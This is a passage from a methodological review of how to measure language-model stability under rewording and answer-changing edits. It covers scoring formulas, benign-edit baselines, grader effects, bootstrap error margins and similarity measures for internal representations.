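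A single failure in 24 attempts therefore lowers this family's pass^4 from 100% to 33.3%. The estimate for one family is very noisy, so the score is useful only as an average over many families.

Comparing the average family pass^4 with the average pass^4 also shows whether failures cluster in the same families. If failures on the four variants were unrelated and all variants were equally hard, the average family pass^4 would be the average pass^4 raised to the fourth power. If a model instead failed every variant in half the families and always solved the rest, both averages would be 50%, while the formula would give 6%. The leading models in *Humanity's First Exam* came within 2 to 8 points of the formula, so failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others.

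### How much of the variation comes from wording

A model's grid of right and wrong answers varies for two reasons: some items are harder than others, and some wordings of the same item cause trouble. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with a standard result in statistics, the law of total variance. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and D is the item, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | D]) + E[Var(Y | D)]

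The first term is the variance between the items' success rates. The second is the average variance within an item, which comes from its different wordings. An item that the model gets right on a share p of its variants has a variance of p(1 − p). Here are four items:

| Item | Share of variants correct (p) | Variance within the item |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0 |
| B | 100% | 0 |
| C | 50% | 0.25 |
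| D | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 62.5% | 0.0625 |

The total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Wording accounts for 0.0625 of it, or 27%. The other 0.172 comes from differences in difficulty, since the model always gets A and B right and always gets D wrong.

Romanou and colleagues call the share of variance due to wording the brittleness score. This score can penalise a good model. If a model got 95% of the variants of every item right, its total variance would be only 0.0475, but its brittleness would be 100%, because all items would be equally hard for it and all the variance would come from wording. Reports should therefore give the variance due to wording as well as its share of the total.

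With one attempt per variant, no calculation can separate wording from random sampling. Suppose item C has four variants and the model gets two of them right. It may always succeed on those two and always fail on the others, in which case wording explains everything. Or it may have a 50% chance on each, in which case wording explains nothing. Repeated attempts distinguish the two cases by splitting the variance into three parts:

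total = between items + between wordings of an item + between attempts at one wording

Romanou and colleagues ran each variant once, so they couldn't separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs, and they describe their figure as an upper limit on that effect. Setting a model's temperature to zero turns off random sampling, but Rabanser and colleagues note that rounding in the hardware and changes in server load can still alter the output.

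*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses the same three sources and adds the condition that the wordings must leave the task, the answer format and the scoring method unchanged. Otherwise, the "wording" part would include the effect of asking for a letter in one version and a sentence in another.

*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of the variance to repeated attempts, but this figure measures shifts in the score of a whole run, so it doesn't show that repeated attempts hardly matter. If a model gains some items by luck and loses about as many, the run's score barely changes, and the variation is counted in the roughly 25% that *ReasonBENCH* leaves unexplained.

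The split also helps a designer decide what to collect more of. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that the variance of a model's average score is

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N)/M

where M is the number of items, N the number of attempts at each, and τ² the variance between items. The same formula works if N counts randomly chosen wordings. With the figures from the four-item example, going from one wording per item to ten reduces the variance by 24%, while doubling the number of items halves it. More wordings are still necessary for estimating stability itself, because one wording per item shows nothing about it.

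### How accuracy limits stability

Comparing the flip rates of a strong model and a weak one partly compares their accuracy, because a model that is nearly always right can switch between right and wrong on only a few items. If a model scores 98% on both the originals and the variants, at most 4% of items can switch, whereas every item could switch if it scores 50% on both.

The same limit affects scores meant to be independent of accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on repeated attempts with (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task, and average the result over tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that it passes half the time scores 0. An agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81, however its failures are distributed across tasks, while an agent with 50% accuracy can score anything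 from 0 to 1.

A model can have low accuracy and still be stable. Lunardi and colleagues found that several of the models that answered paraphrases most consistently had low accuracy.

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that once a model has mastered a task, it will also be robust on that task, so researchers may have little need to study robustness separately. They gave nine open-weight models 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. They tested each example in 24 configurations, combining two versions of the prompt, two numbers of solved examples, three kinds of random noise and two temperatures. They counted a model as robust on an example only if all 24 answers matched.

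Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB's film reviews, the models scored 95–97% and were robust on 81–94% of the examples.

To show that this goes beyond what high accuracy guarantees, they calculated a random baseline, which assumes that a model has the same chance of success on every example and in every configuration. At 97% accuracy, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. Below about 80% accuracy, it is close to zero. The baselines for IMDB ranged from 33% to 54%. All the models scored well above their baselines.

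However, this baseline is easy to beat. A model that always gets the same 97 reviews right and gives the same wrong answers to the other 3 has 97% accuracy and perfect robustness. Beating the baseline shows that a model's errors are concentrated on certain examples, as happens whenever some examples are harder than others, but it doesn't show that mastering a task causes robustness.

Some of the study's results also point to differences between models. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the examples and the smaller one on 56%. The overall correlation probably comes largely from the contrast between easy and hard datasets, which can hide these differences between models.

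The supporting evidence from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, has a similar weakness. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score (0.63) but an accuracy of 4%. ToRR measures how much a model's score varies across versions of an example, so a model that fails every time looks stable.

The tests were also fairly mild. The paraphrases changed each dataset's prompt template but kept the original wording of the questions. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions, GPT-4.1, which got 94.0% of a set of grade-school math problems right, gave conflicting results in 15% of the families. The researchers agree that stronger models tend to be more stable, but found the all-correct score stayed below ordinary accuracy even for the best ones.

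Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. On two agent benchmarks, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Their overall reliability score includes consistency, robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts its success. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Both studies may be right about what they measured. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared easy tasks with hard ones and asked for short answers, while Rabanser and colleagues followed successive models on long tasks that none had mastered.

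High accuracy is thus a reason to expect stability on an easy task, but a benchmark still has to measure it. The comparison is fairer between models with similar accuracy, or after correcting for accuracy. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) applies such a correction to the noise between copies of a model trained from different random seeds, rescaling it so that pure chance would give about 0.32 at any accuracy. HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, still scored 0.62, so the models' accuracy level doesn't fully explain its instability.

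### Scoring both kinds of edit together

When a family contains both rewordings and answer-changing edits, each variant has its own correct answer. The family counts as solved only if the model gets the original right, keeps that answer after every rewording, and gives the new answer after every answer-changing edit:

joint score = (1/n) Σᵢ Πⱼ [answer to variant j of item i = correct answer to that variant]

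The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The joint score is the all-correct score applied to a mixed family. On the marble problem, the solver that always subtracts and the one that looks for "lost" each get two of the three versions right (67%), but have a joint score of zero.

An average over variants is a poor substitute for counting the families a model solves completely. If a family has an original, five rewordings and one answer-changing edit, a model that always repeats the correct answer to the original scores 86%. Multiplying the overall success rates on the two kinds of edit also fails. A model that handles only the rewordings in half of the families and only the answer-changing edits in the other half would score 25%, although it solves no family completely.

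The separate rates are still worth reporting, because a joint score of zero doesn't show which kind of edit caused the failure. For answer-changing edits, the designer should again count repeats of the old answer separately from other errors. *Humanity's First Exam* allows a variant to have a different answer from the original but doesn't require it, so its family scores don't separate the two abilities.

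The tissue-image systems show why the second kind of edit matters. SlideChat's answers were the most stable of the four when the researchers reworded the questions. But its accuracy also stayed the same when they removed the image or replaced it with the wrong one, so its answers were stable partly because they didn't depend on the image.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score models on answer-changing edits to multiple-choice questions. A language model changes the question so that none of the original options is correct, then adds "none of the above", and the model under test passes if it selects that option. If only the edited questions include this option, it is always correct, so a model can pass by selecting it whenever it appears. Adding it to the original question and its rewordings, where it is wrong, can prevent this.

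### Which score to use

| Question | Score | Report it with |
|---|---|---|
| Does rewording lower the average result? | Accuracy drop | The flip rate, because gains can hide losses |
| How often does an edit change the answer? | Flip rate | Accuracy, and whether the rate includes only changes from right to wrong |
| How low can the result go with an unlucky format? | Worst-variant accuracy | The number of formats tried |
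| How many items does the model get right in every version? | All-correct score | The number of variants per family and the error rate of the edits |
| How far does the model agree with itself? | PC@k | The accuracy of the most common answer |
| Can the model succeed if it gets several tries? | pass@k | pass^k |
| Does the model succeed every time? | pass^k | The number of attempts and the estimation formula |
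| Does it succeed every time on every version? | Family pass^k | Mean accuracy and the number of families |
| Does wording or difficulty cause more of the variation? | Variance split | The variance due to wording, from repeated attempts |
| Does the answer change when it should and only then? | Joint score | Separate rates for the two kinds of edit |

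## Separating a real effect from noise and grading errors

A model's answer may change after an edit for reasons other than the one being tested. Swapping a patient's gender in a medical question also changes the wording, and the model might have reacted the same way to any other change of a word or two. It might even have given a different answer to the same text on a second run. Sometimes the answer is the same but in a new form, and the grader fails to recognise it.

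### A baseline of harmless edits

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested the first possibility on 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They left out questions where gender was clinically relevant, then made two versions of each of the rest. One swapped every gendered word, and the other paraphrased a single sentence. These are the shares of answers that changed for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

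| Model size | Gender swap | Paraphrase | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.27 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.04 |

Compared with the paraphrases, there is little sign that the smaller model responds to gender more than to wording in general, although its 14.9% figure would look like clear evidence of a gender effect without that comparison. The larger model does seem to respond more to gender, but the excess is 1.4 percentage points, far less than its raw figure of 7.4%.

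The paraphrase column is a benign-edit baseline. It shows how much harmless edits of the same size change the output. A perturbation benchmark also needs this baseline for edits that change the correct answer. If a model changes its answer on 15% of marble problems when "lost" becomes "found", and on 15% when the problem is reworded without changing its meaning, the first result is no evidence that the model responds to the verb.

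The paraphrase used for comparison has to change as much of the text as the targeted edit does, because larger rewordings change more answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer to one yes/no question 6% of the time when paraphrases altered 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, and 14% of the time when they altered 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tokens that each targeted edit changes and have GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If a draft falls outside that range, they give GPT-5.2 the measured share and have it try again, up to 50 times. For a gender swap that altered one token out of 58, the matching paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache".

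### Changes too small to flip an answer

A flip rate doesn't measure changes that leave the most probable answer unchanged. If an edit lowers a model's probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes", although "no" has become three times as likely.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) registers such shifts. Let P and Q be the model's probabilities over the possible answers before and after the edit, and let M be their average, (P + Q)/2. Then

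JSD = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k))

where k runs over the answers. The result is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. In the example, M gives "yes" 0.90 and "no" 0.10. The first sum is 0.95 log₂(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 log₂(0.05/0.10) = 0.024, the second comes to 0.018, and half of each adds up to 0.021.

Here is that item next to a paraphrase of it and a borderline item:

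| Edit | Probability of "yes" | Flip? | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap | 0.95 → 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| Paraphrase of the same item | 0.95 → 0.93 | No | 0.001 |
| Any edit to a borderline item | 0.51 → 0.49 | Yes | 0.0003 |

The flip rate counts only the last row, where the model's probabilities barely moved.

For each item i, Yang and colleagues subtract the paraphrase's divergence from that of the targeted edit:

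Δᵢ = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, paraphrase)

For the item in the table, Δ is 0.020. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the average Δ is above zero by more than chance would explain. Pairing helps because some items are unstable under any edit, and the subtraction removes much of that instability.

One study compared the measures by adding noise and an effect of known size to a model's real outputs, then counting how often each test found the effect. In one condition with moderate effects, the test based on Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) found the effect nearly every time, while the test based on flip rate found it little more often than its 5% false-alarm rate. The gap was widest on a question that the model answered "yes" in 99 of 100 cases, because few answers were close enough to the boundary between "yes" and "no" to flip.

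JSD requires the model's answer probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Next-token probabilities also mean little for a long free-form answer.

### What survives the comparison

The MedPerturb dataset tests whether medically irrelevant edits change a model's advice. The original paper reported that gender and writing style influenced language models more than they influenced human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated part of that study with a baseline. They used 100 patient descriptions and three yes/no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as "really" and exclamations.

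The study ran 120 tests across two Llama models and five measures of change. Only 5 were significant after a correction for multiple tests. All 5 involved colourful language on the smaller model, and none involved gender.

The choice of baseline affected this result. Several more of the style edits appeared significant when the baseline was a fixed sentence added at the start ("A family member came with me to the appointment"). But the style edits typically changed over half of the tokens, far more than one short sentence does. The matched paraphrases often changed too little as well. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 22% of the paraphrases came within the tolerance, and all the others fell below it. A baseline that changes too little is easier to exceed, so the effect of colourful language is less certain, but the null result for uncertain phrases is more convincing.

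The method can detect a strong effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the gender swap changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, far above the baseline.

It could still miss a subtler bias, because all five measures ignore direction. Suppose a gender swap and a paraphrase each change 14 answers out of 100. The paraphrase moves 7 patients towards treatment and 7 away from it, while changing men to women moves all 14 away. The flip rates are equal, but only the changes from the gender swap disadvantage women.

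When there is reason to expect a particular direction, Yang and colleagues use a regression instead:

Δyᵢ = β dᵢ + εᵢ

Here Δyᵢ is the output after the targeted edit minus the output after the baseline edit, with its sign kept. The variable dᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the remaining noise. Paraphrase effects with no consistent direction average out, but a consistent effect in one direction shows up in β.

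They applied this to 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, asking two Qwen3 models to name each person's profession. The output y was the log-odds of "professor". For both models β was about −0.5, so a swap to female multiplied the odds of "professor" by roughly 0.6. The larger model's flip rate exceeded the baseline by only 0.7 percentage points, which would have suggested almost no bias. Most of the models' answers were so confident that a shift of this size rarely changed them. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate for Qwen3-8B was no longer significant, but JSD and the regression still detected the bias.

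Their reanalysis of DiscrimEval is harder to interpret. This benchmark asks for yes/no decisions about people with different demographic profiles. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, nearly tripling the odds. Yet none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly different effect from matched paraphrases. These tests again ignored whether a change made "yes" more or less likely, and they covered only 70 scenarios, so they don't show whether the model consistently favours some groups.

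### Asking the same question again

A second control is to sample several answers to the unchanged prompt, which shows how much a model's answers vary without any edit. Yang and colleagues drew ten answers to each original MedPerturb prompt and ten to each edited one. They then pooled the 20 answers, repeatedly shuffled them into two groups of ten, and checked whether the real groups differed more than the shuffled ones.

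Of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 passed this test, including two with gender swaps on the larger model. But 12 of those 14 did not have a significantly larger effect than paraphrases on any measure. The two tests use different statistics, which may explain some of the difference in results. Still, passing the repeated-sampling test shows only that the new text affects the model, and that effect could come from its wording.

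Repeated sampling also helps show whether rewording itself has an effect. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven wordings of each question from three benchmarks and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to one wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rates were 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% within one wording. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers could rarely differ in correctness.

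Even when the models always chose the most probable token, repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2–4.9% of cases. An increase in the number of distinct answers isn't enough to show sensitivity to wording, because adding paraphrases can never lower that number and repeated runs of a single wording can also raise it. Lunardi and colleagues found that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added, and took this as a sign of confusion.

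The size of this noise depends on the task and on what is measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase and Gonnermann-Müller, 2026) attributes 11% of the variance in originality to repeated sampling from the same model and 36% to the prompt. For the number of ideas, repeated sampling accounts for 34% of the variance and the prompt for only 4%. With one sample per prompt, much of the variation in the number of ideas could be mistaken for an effect of wording.

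Subtracting the noise can create the opposite mistake, making a noisy model look less sensitive to wording than it is. Suppose a model says "yes" 70% of the time under one wording and 30% under another. Two answers to the same wording agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and two answers to different wordings agree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The difference is 16 points, although the change in wording moved the probability of "yes" by 40 points. For a model that switches from always "yes" to always "no", both figures would be 100 points.

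*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measures how consistently language models grade text. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was called directly, its repeated ratings of a summary's coherence agreed 99.8% of the time under the same instructions and 79.2% when the instructions were reworded. Inside software for running agents, the figures fell to 68.4% and 56.0%. The apparent effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, even though the ratings had become less consistent on both measures. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference when a model's agreement under the same instructions is below 90%.

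### Changes that come from the grader

Hua and colleagues showed in *Flaw or Artifact?* that changing the grader can remove much of a model's apparent sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates that changed the instructions and the requested answer format but not the question.

On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, grading with a language-model judge cut the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy from 0.28 to 0.005. It also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

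Some of the older graders made obvious mistakes. One scored answers to questions about stories by counting shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half marks when the reference answer was "50 years". A better grader doesn't have to be a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language model grader's. Llama-2's standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02 when Hua and colleagues changed its grader, so newer models don't explain the greater stability.

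Faghih and colleagues found substantial sensitivity a year later, even though they also used answer-checking programs and language-model judges. The two papers seem to conflict mainly because they emphasise different quantities. Hua and colleagues focus on average accuracy, which can stay the same while individual answers change. In their human-graded sample, 14% of Gemma-2's ARC-Challenge answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. If 140 questions out of 1,000 were each answered correctly half the time, independently of one another, the standard deviation of the total would be √(140 × 0.25), or about 6 questions. This is a standard deviation of 0.006 in accuracy, close to the 0.005 that Hua and colleagues observed.

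The two papers' results are much closer when compared question by question. In the human-graded answers from GPT-4.1 mini, correctness varied across templates on 12% of SimpleQA questions and 32% of MATH problems. For the typical model tested by Faghih and colleagues, correctness varied across wordings on 6% of SimpleQA questions and 20–24% of the problems in a subset of MATH.

The remaining differences probably have several causes. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, which can change how a model approaches a problem in ways that a new instruction may not. They also found the most variation on TruthfulQA, which Hua and colleagues didn't test. On that benchmark, correctness depended on the wording for 55% of questions.

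The effect of rewording also varies by model. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, sampled 20 answers per question from small open models and found that accuracy on the original wording could differ by 15 points from the average over reworded prompts. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the gap on one of the same tasks was at most about 8 points. On MMLU, by contrast, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four prompts, which fits the stable averages that Hua and colleagues found.

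A language model used as a grader can also be sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 models two versions of the same grading instructions and compared their verdicts, subtracting each model's disagreement with itself:

| Task | Average loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
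| Choosing the response people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 3.4 points |

Seven of the graders came from one company, and related models may share the same weaknesses. After the researchers allowed for this, only the first two losses were clearly above 2 points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. Much of the loss on coherence came from small moves along the scale, since it fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the five ratings to "high" and "low".

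The result on ARC-Challenge still holds. The grader there only had to decide whether an answer matched a reference, which is easier than rating coherence. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o mini as the grader barely changed the scores. The choice of grader can matter much more when there is no reference answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* also examined a safety benchmark with three graders. Differences between the graders' average scores accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%.

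A perturbation benchmark should use the same grader and grading instructions for every version of an item. Running the grader twice on the same sample of answers shows how often the grade flips even though the answer is the same. People can then check some of the flips between versions to see whether the answer really changed.

### Resampling whole families

Even a valid comparison needs an error margin. The variants in an item family aren't independent evidence, because a model that can't solve the marble problem will probably fail most of its rewordings. With 100 families of ten variants and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 1.3 points if results within a family are uncorrelated, 3.0 points if their correlation is 0.5, and 4.0 points if every family is entirely right or entirely wrong. In the last case, the 1,000 variants give no more information about average accuracy than 100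 questions would.

A clustered bootstrap accounts for this without requiring an estimate of the correlation, and Jo and Wilson use one for reworded benchmarks. It works as follows:

1. Draw 100 families at random from the original 100, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all variants and repeated answers of each family drawn.
3. Recalculate the score.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

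When the score is the difference between a targeted edit and its baseline, the two results for each item must be drawn together. Drawing them separately would discard the pairing and needlessly widen the range.

Resampling may need a larger unit than the family. The 250 passage-comparison items in *JudgeSense* come from only 50 search topics, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also resampled by topic, and their conclusions held. In a benchmark built from templates, all problems generated from the same template should likewise be resampled together.

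More repeated answers can't replace more families, because they don't reduce the variation between questions. Averaging them is still worthwhile, because they can vary a lot themselves. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that the variation between repeated answers was usually larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy would need to differ by 11 points for a significant result if their scores were treated as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduces this to 2–4 points.

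## Measuring the stability of internal representations

Rewording an input almost always changes a model's internal representation, even when the answer stays the same. Even an extra space can change the tokens, and the vectors in later layers then differ too. Some change is therefore normal, and a benchmark has to establish how much counts as large. The result depends on which layer and tokens the benchmark reads, how it normalises the vectors and how it measures the distance between them.

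The choice of tokens matters because most language models compute a token's vector only from that token and the ones before it. In "Maya had 12 marbles. Yesterday she lost 5 marbles", the vector for the first "marbles" can't reflect the loss. The last token's vector can reflect the whole text, so many studies use it alone. Others average the vectors of several tokens, which obscures the word order, or preserve the order by joining the vectors end to end into one long vector.

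Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared joining a sentence's token vectors with averaging them in DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters. Joining the vectors made sentences with the same grammar look more alike, while averaging them did this for sentences with the same meaning. In an informal check, using only the last token's vector gave similar patterns but a weaker signal.

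A last-token vector also depends on how the text ends. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) add "The previous sentence is about" to the end of every text before they read the last token. They do this to draw out the text's content, but it also makes the last token the same in every version.

For normalisation, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, standardise each coordinate hⱼ of a vector:

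zⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ

Here μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of that coordinate over a large collection of texts. Without this standardization, a few coordinates with large values can dominate every comparison. The originals and the variants need the same μⱼ and σⱼ, because centring each group separately would remove any shift that all the variants share.

### Why raw cosine similarity misleads

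The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖). It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a model's vectors have only two coordinates, and the first is close to 10 for every text:

| Text | Vector | Raw cosine with the original | Distance from the original | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
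| Original marble problem | (10, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reworded | (10, 0.2) | 0.9998 | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| "Lost" becomes "found" | (10, 0.6) | 0.9982 | 0.6 | 0.32 |
| Unrelated text | (9.6, −0.5) | 0.9986 | 0.64 | −0.37 |

The raw cosines for the rewording and the changed meaning both round to 1.00, although one vector moved three times as far as the other. The unrelated text appears closer to the original than the problem with one changed word. All four vectors point in nearly the same direction because of the first coordinate, which carries little information about how the texts differ.

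Centring subtracts the average vector over many texts, here (9.8, 0). The original becomes (0.2, 0), the rewording (0.2, 0.2) and the changed problem (0.2, 0.6). The cosine with the original is now about 0.71 for the rewording and 0.32 for the changed problem, a clear difference.

Even centred vectors can be similar for reasons unrelated to meaning, for example because all the texts are short word problems. Comparing them with random pairs of such problems corrects for this. If s is the average similarity between originals and rewordings, and s₀ is the average for the random pairs, then

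corrected similarity = (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀)

An average similarity of 0.98 for rewordings is impressive if random pairs average 0.20, since the value corrected for this baseline is 0.975. If random pairs average 0.95, the corrected value is only 0.60.

Neither correction shows whether the representation changes when it should. For that, the designer needs to measure both kinds of edit. If h(x) is the standardised representation of item x, x′ a rewording and x″ an answer-changing edit, then

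movement ratio = average ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ / average ‖h(x″) − h(x)‖

In the table, the ratio is 0.2/0.6, or one third. A ratio well below 1 means that changes in meaning move the representation much further than rewordings do. As with the benign-edit baseline, the two kinds of edit should change similar amounts of text.

If a model gave every text the same vector, its representations would be perfectly stable but useless. All its cosines would be 1, and its movement ratio would be undefined (0/0). Vectors that barely move are harder to spot, because the ratio of two tiny distances can still look good. The designer should therefore also report both distances as shares of the typical distance between unrelated texts. Using the one unrelated text in the table, these shares are 31% for the rewording and 94% for the changed meaning.

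### Comparing whole sets of vectors

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of vectors instead of an item and its variant. Let X hold the vectors of n original texts, one per row, with the average row subtracted. Let Y hold the vectors of their rewordings in the same order, centred separately. The table K = XXᵀ then gives the similarity between every two originals, and L = YYᵀ gives the similarity between every two rewordings. The simplest form of CKA is

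CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables. It equals 1 if the tables differ only in scale. X and Y can have different numbers of columns, so CKA can compare models whose vectors have different dimensions.

CKA is less suitable for a perturbation benchmark. If changing "lost" to "found" moved every problem's representation by the same amount in the same direction, the representations would clearly reflect the change. But CKA centres the two sets separately, which would remove the shift and give a score of exactly 1.

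CKA can also be high for unrelated vectors. If X and Y contain random numbers, with p coordinates for each of n texts, CKA is about p/(p + n), because each text's similarity with itself dominates both tables. For 100 texts and 4,096 coordinates, CKA is about 0.98. Some corrected versions leave out these self-similarities. Shuffling the order of the rewordings provides a baseline for any version.

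A single outlier causes a similar problem. If one text lies 100 units from the others, which are about 1 unit apart, its similarities dominate both tables. Even if all the other texts changed places, CKA would still be above 0.99.

Acevedo and colleagues chose a different measure because earlier studies had found that CKA gives very weak signals in high-dimensional data. They compare neighbours. If sentence 40 is the closest to sentence 12 among the originals, they check where paraphrase 40 ranks by distance from paraphrase 12. They do this for every sentence, and again in the opposite direction. With N sentences and an average rank of r, their score amounts to

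similarity = 1 − 2r/N

Unrelated sets have an average rank of about N/2 and score 0, while sets with the same nearest neighbours score almost 1. For 2,000 sentences, a score of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of 300, so even sets with a high score can have quite different nearest neighbours. Like CKA, this measure is unaffected by any shift that all the items share.

### How similarity changes from layer to layer

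Acevedo and colleagues applied their measure to about 2,000 sentences of at most ten words. Each sentence had a paraphrase and a partner with the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" had the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" and the partner "We can barely see the stars". Randomly paired sentences scored 0 at every layer.

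Paraphrases scored low in the early layers, high in the middle layers and lower again in the last. The researchers suggest that early layers mostly reflect the words and grammar, which differ between paraphrases, and that the model combines these into a shared meaning in later layers. The last layer prepares the next word of output.

Paired sentences with the same grammar scored above 0.7 for similarity at every layer when the researchers joined the token vectors. High similarity in the middle layers therefore doesn't necessarily reflect meaning. A rewording that only swaps synonyms may look stable partly because it keeps the same grammar.

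To isolate the part that does reflect meaning, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of each sentence's translations into six languages. They then removed the component of the sentence's vector X that points along this average T:

X − (X·T/‖T‖²)T

Paraphrases became much less similar, mainly in the middle layers. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence had a smaller effect.

They also removed the component associated with grammar, and whether this seemed to help or hurt depended on the measure. Paraphrases became less similar by the neighbour measure. But when the researchers looked for each sentence's paraphrase by cosine similarity, it was among the three closest matches 90% of the time, up from 85% (both figures are for the best layer).

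Li, Deng and Nie (2025), in *TOKDRIFT*, found a similar layer profile for computer code. They made edits that don't change a program's behaviour, such as adding a space or renaming "sortedLst" to "sorted_lst". In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, they compared the vectors of the last token in each edited part before and after the edit. The cosine similarity was near 0 at the input layer, where different tokens have different vectors. It rose and mostly levelled off in the middle layers, then fell at the last layer.

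Two edits still had low similarity in the middle layers: adding a space inside empty parentheses, and adding one between a closing parenthesis and a full stop. On GitHub, the spaced forms are at most 0.14% as common as the usual ones, the lowest shares among the spacing edits the researchers could check. The edit to empty parentheses was also among those that most often changed whether a model's output was correct. The similarities are raw cosines, so the height of the middle plateau is hard to interpret without unrelated pairs for comparison, but the gap between edits at the same layer is more informative.

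The same model can look unstable at an early layer and stable at a middle one, and layer numbers don't correspond across models. In Gemma 3 12B, Acevedo and colleagues saw the representations of paraphrases become similar earlier, then less similar. A benchmark should report the whole profile across layers, or choose a layer for each model using items excluded from the final score.

### Whether the model or the tool is unstable

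Researchers often read a representation through a tool such as a probe. If the tool's output changes, either the model's activations changed substantially or the tool is very sensitive to small changes. One safeguard is to keep the tool fixed while changing the text, and another is to read the same activations with a second tool.

Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use their method P-StaT to measure how stably 21 open models separate true statements from others. The statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Some are about things from fiction, such as the city of Bikini Bottom, and others are about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk in Jamoates.

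The researchers first trained a probe to accept only true statements. Then they relabelled a group of fictional or invented statements as true and trained a second probe with the new labels. The retraction rate is the share of true statements accepted by the first probe that the second probe rejects. It stayed below 2% for statements about cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words.

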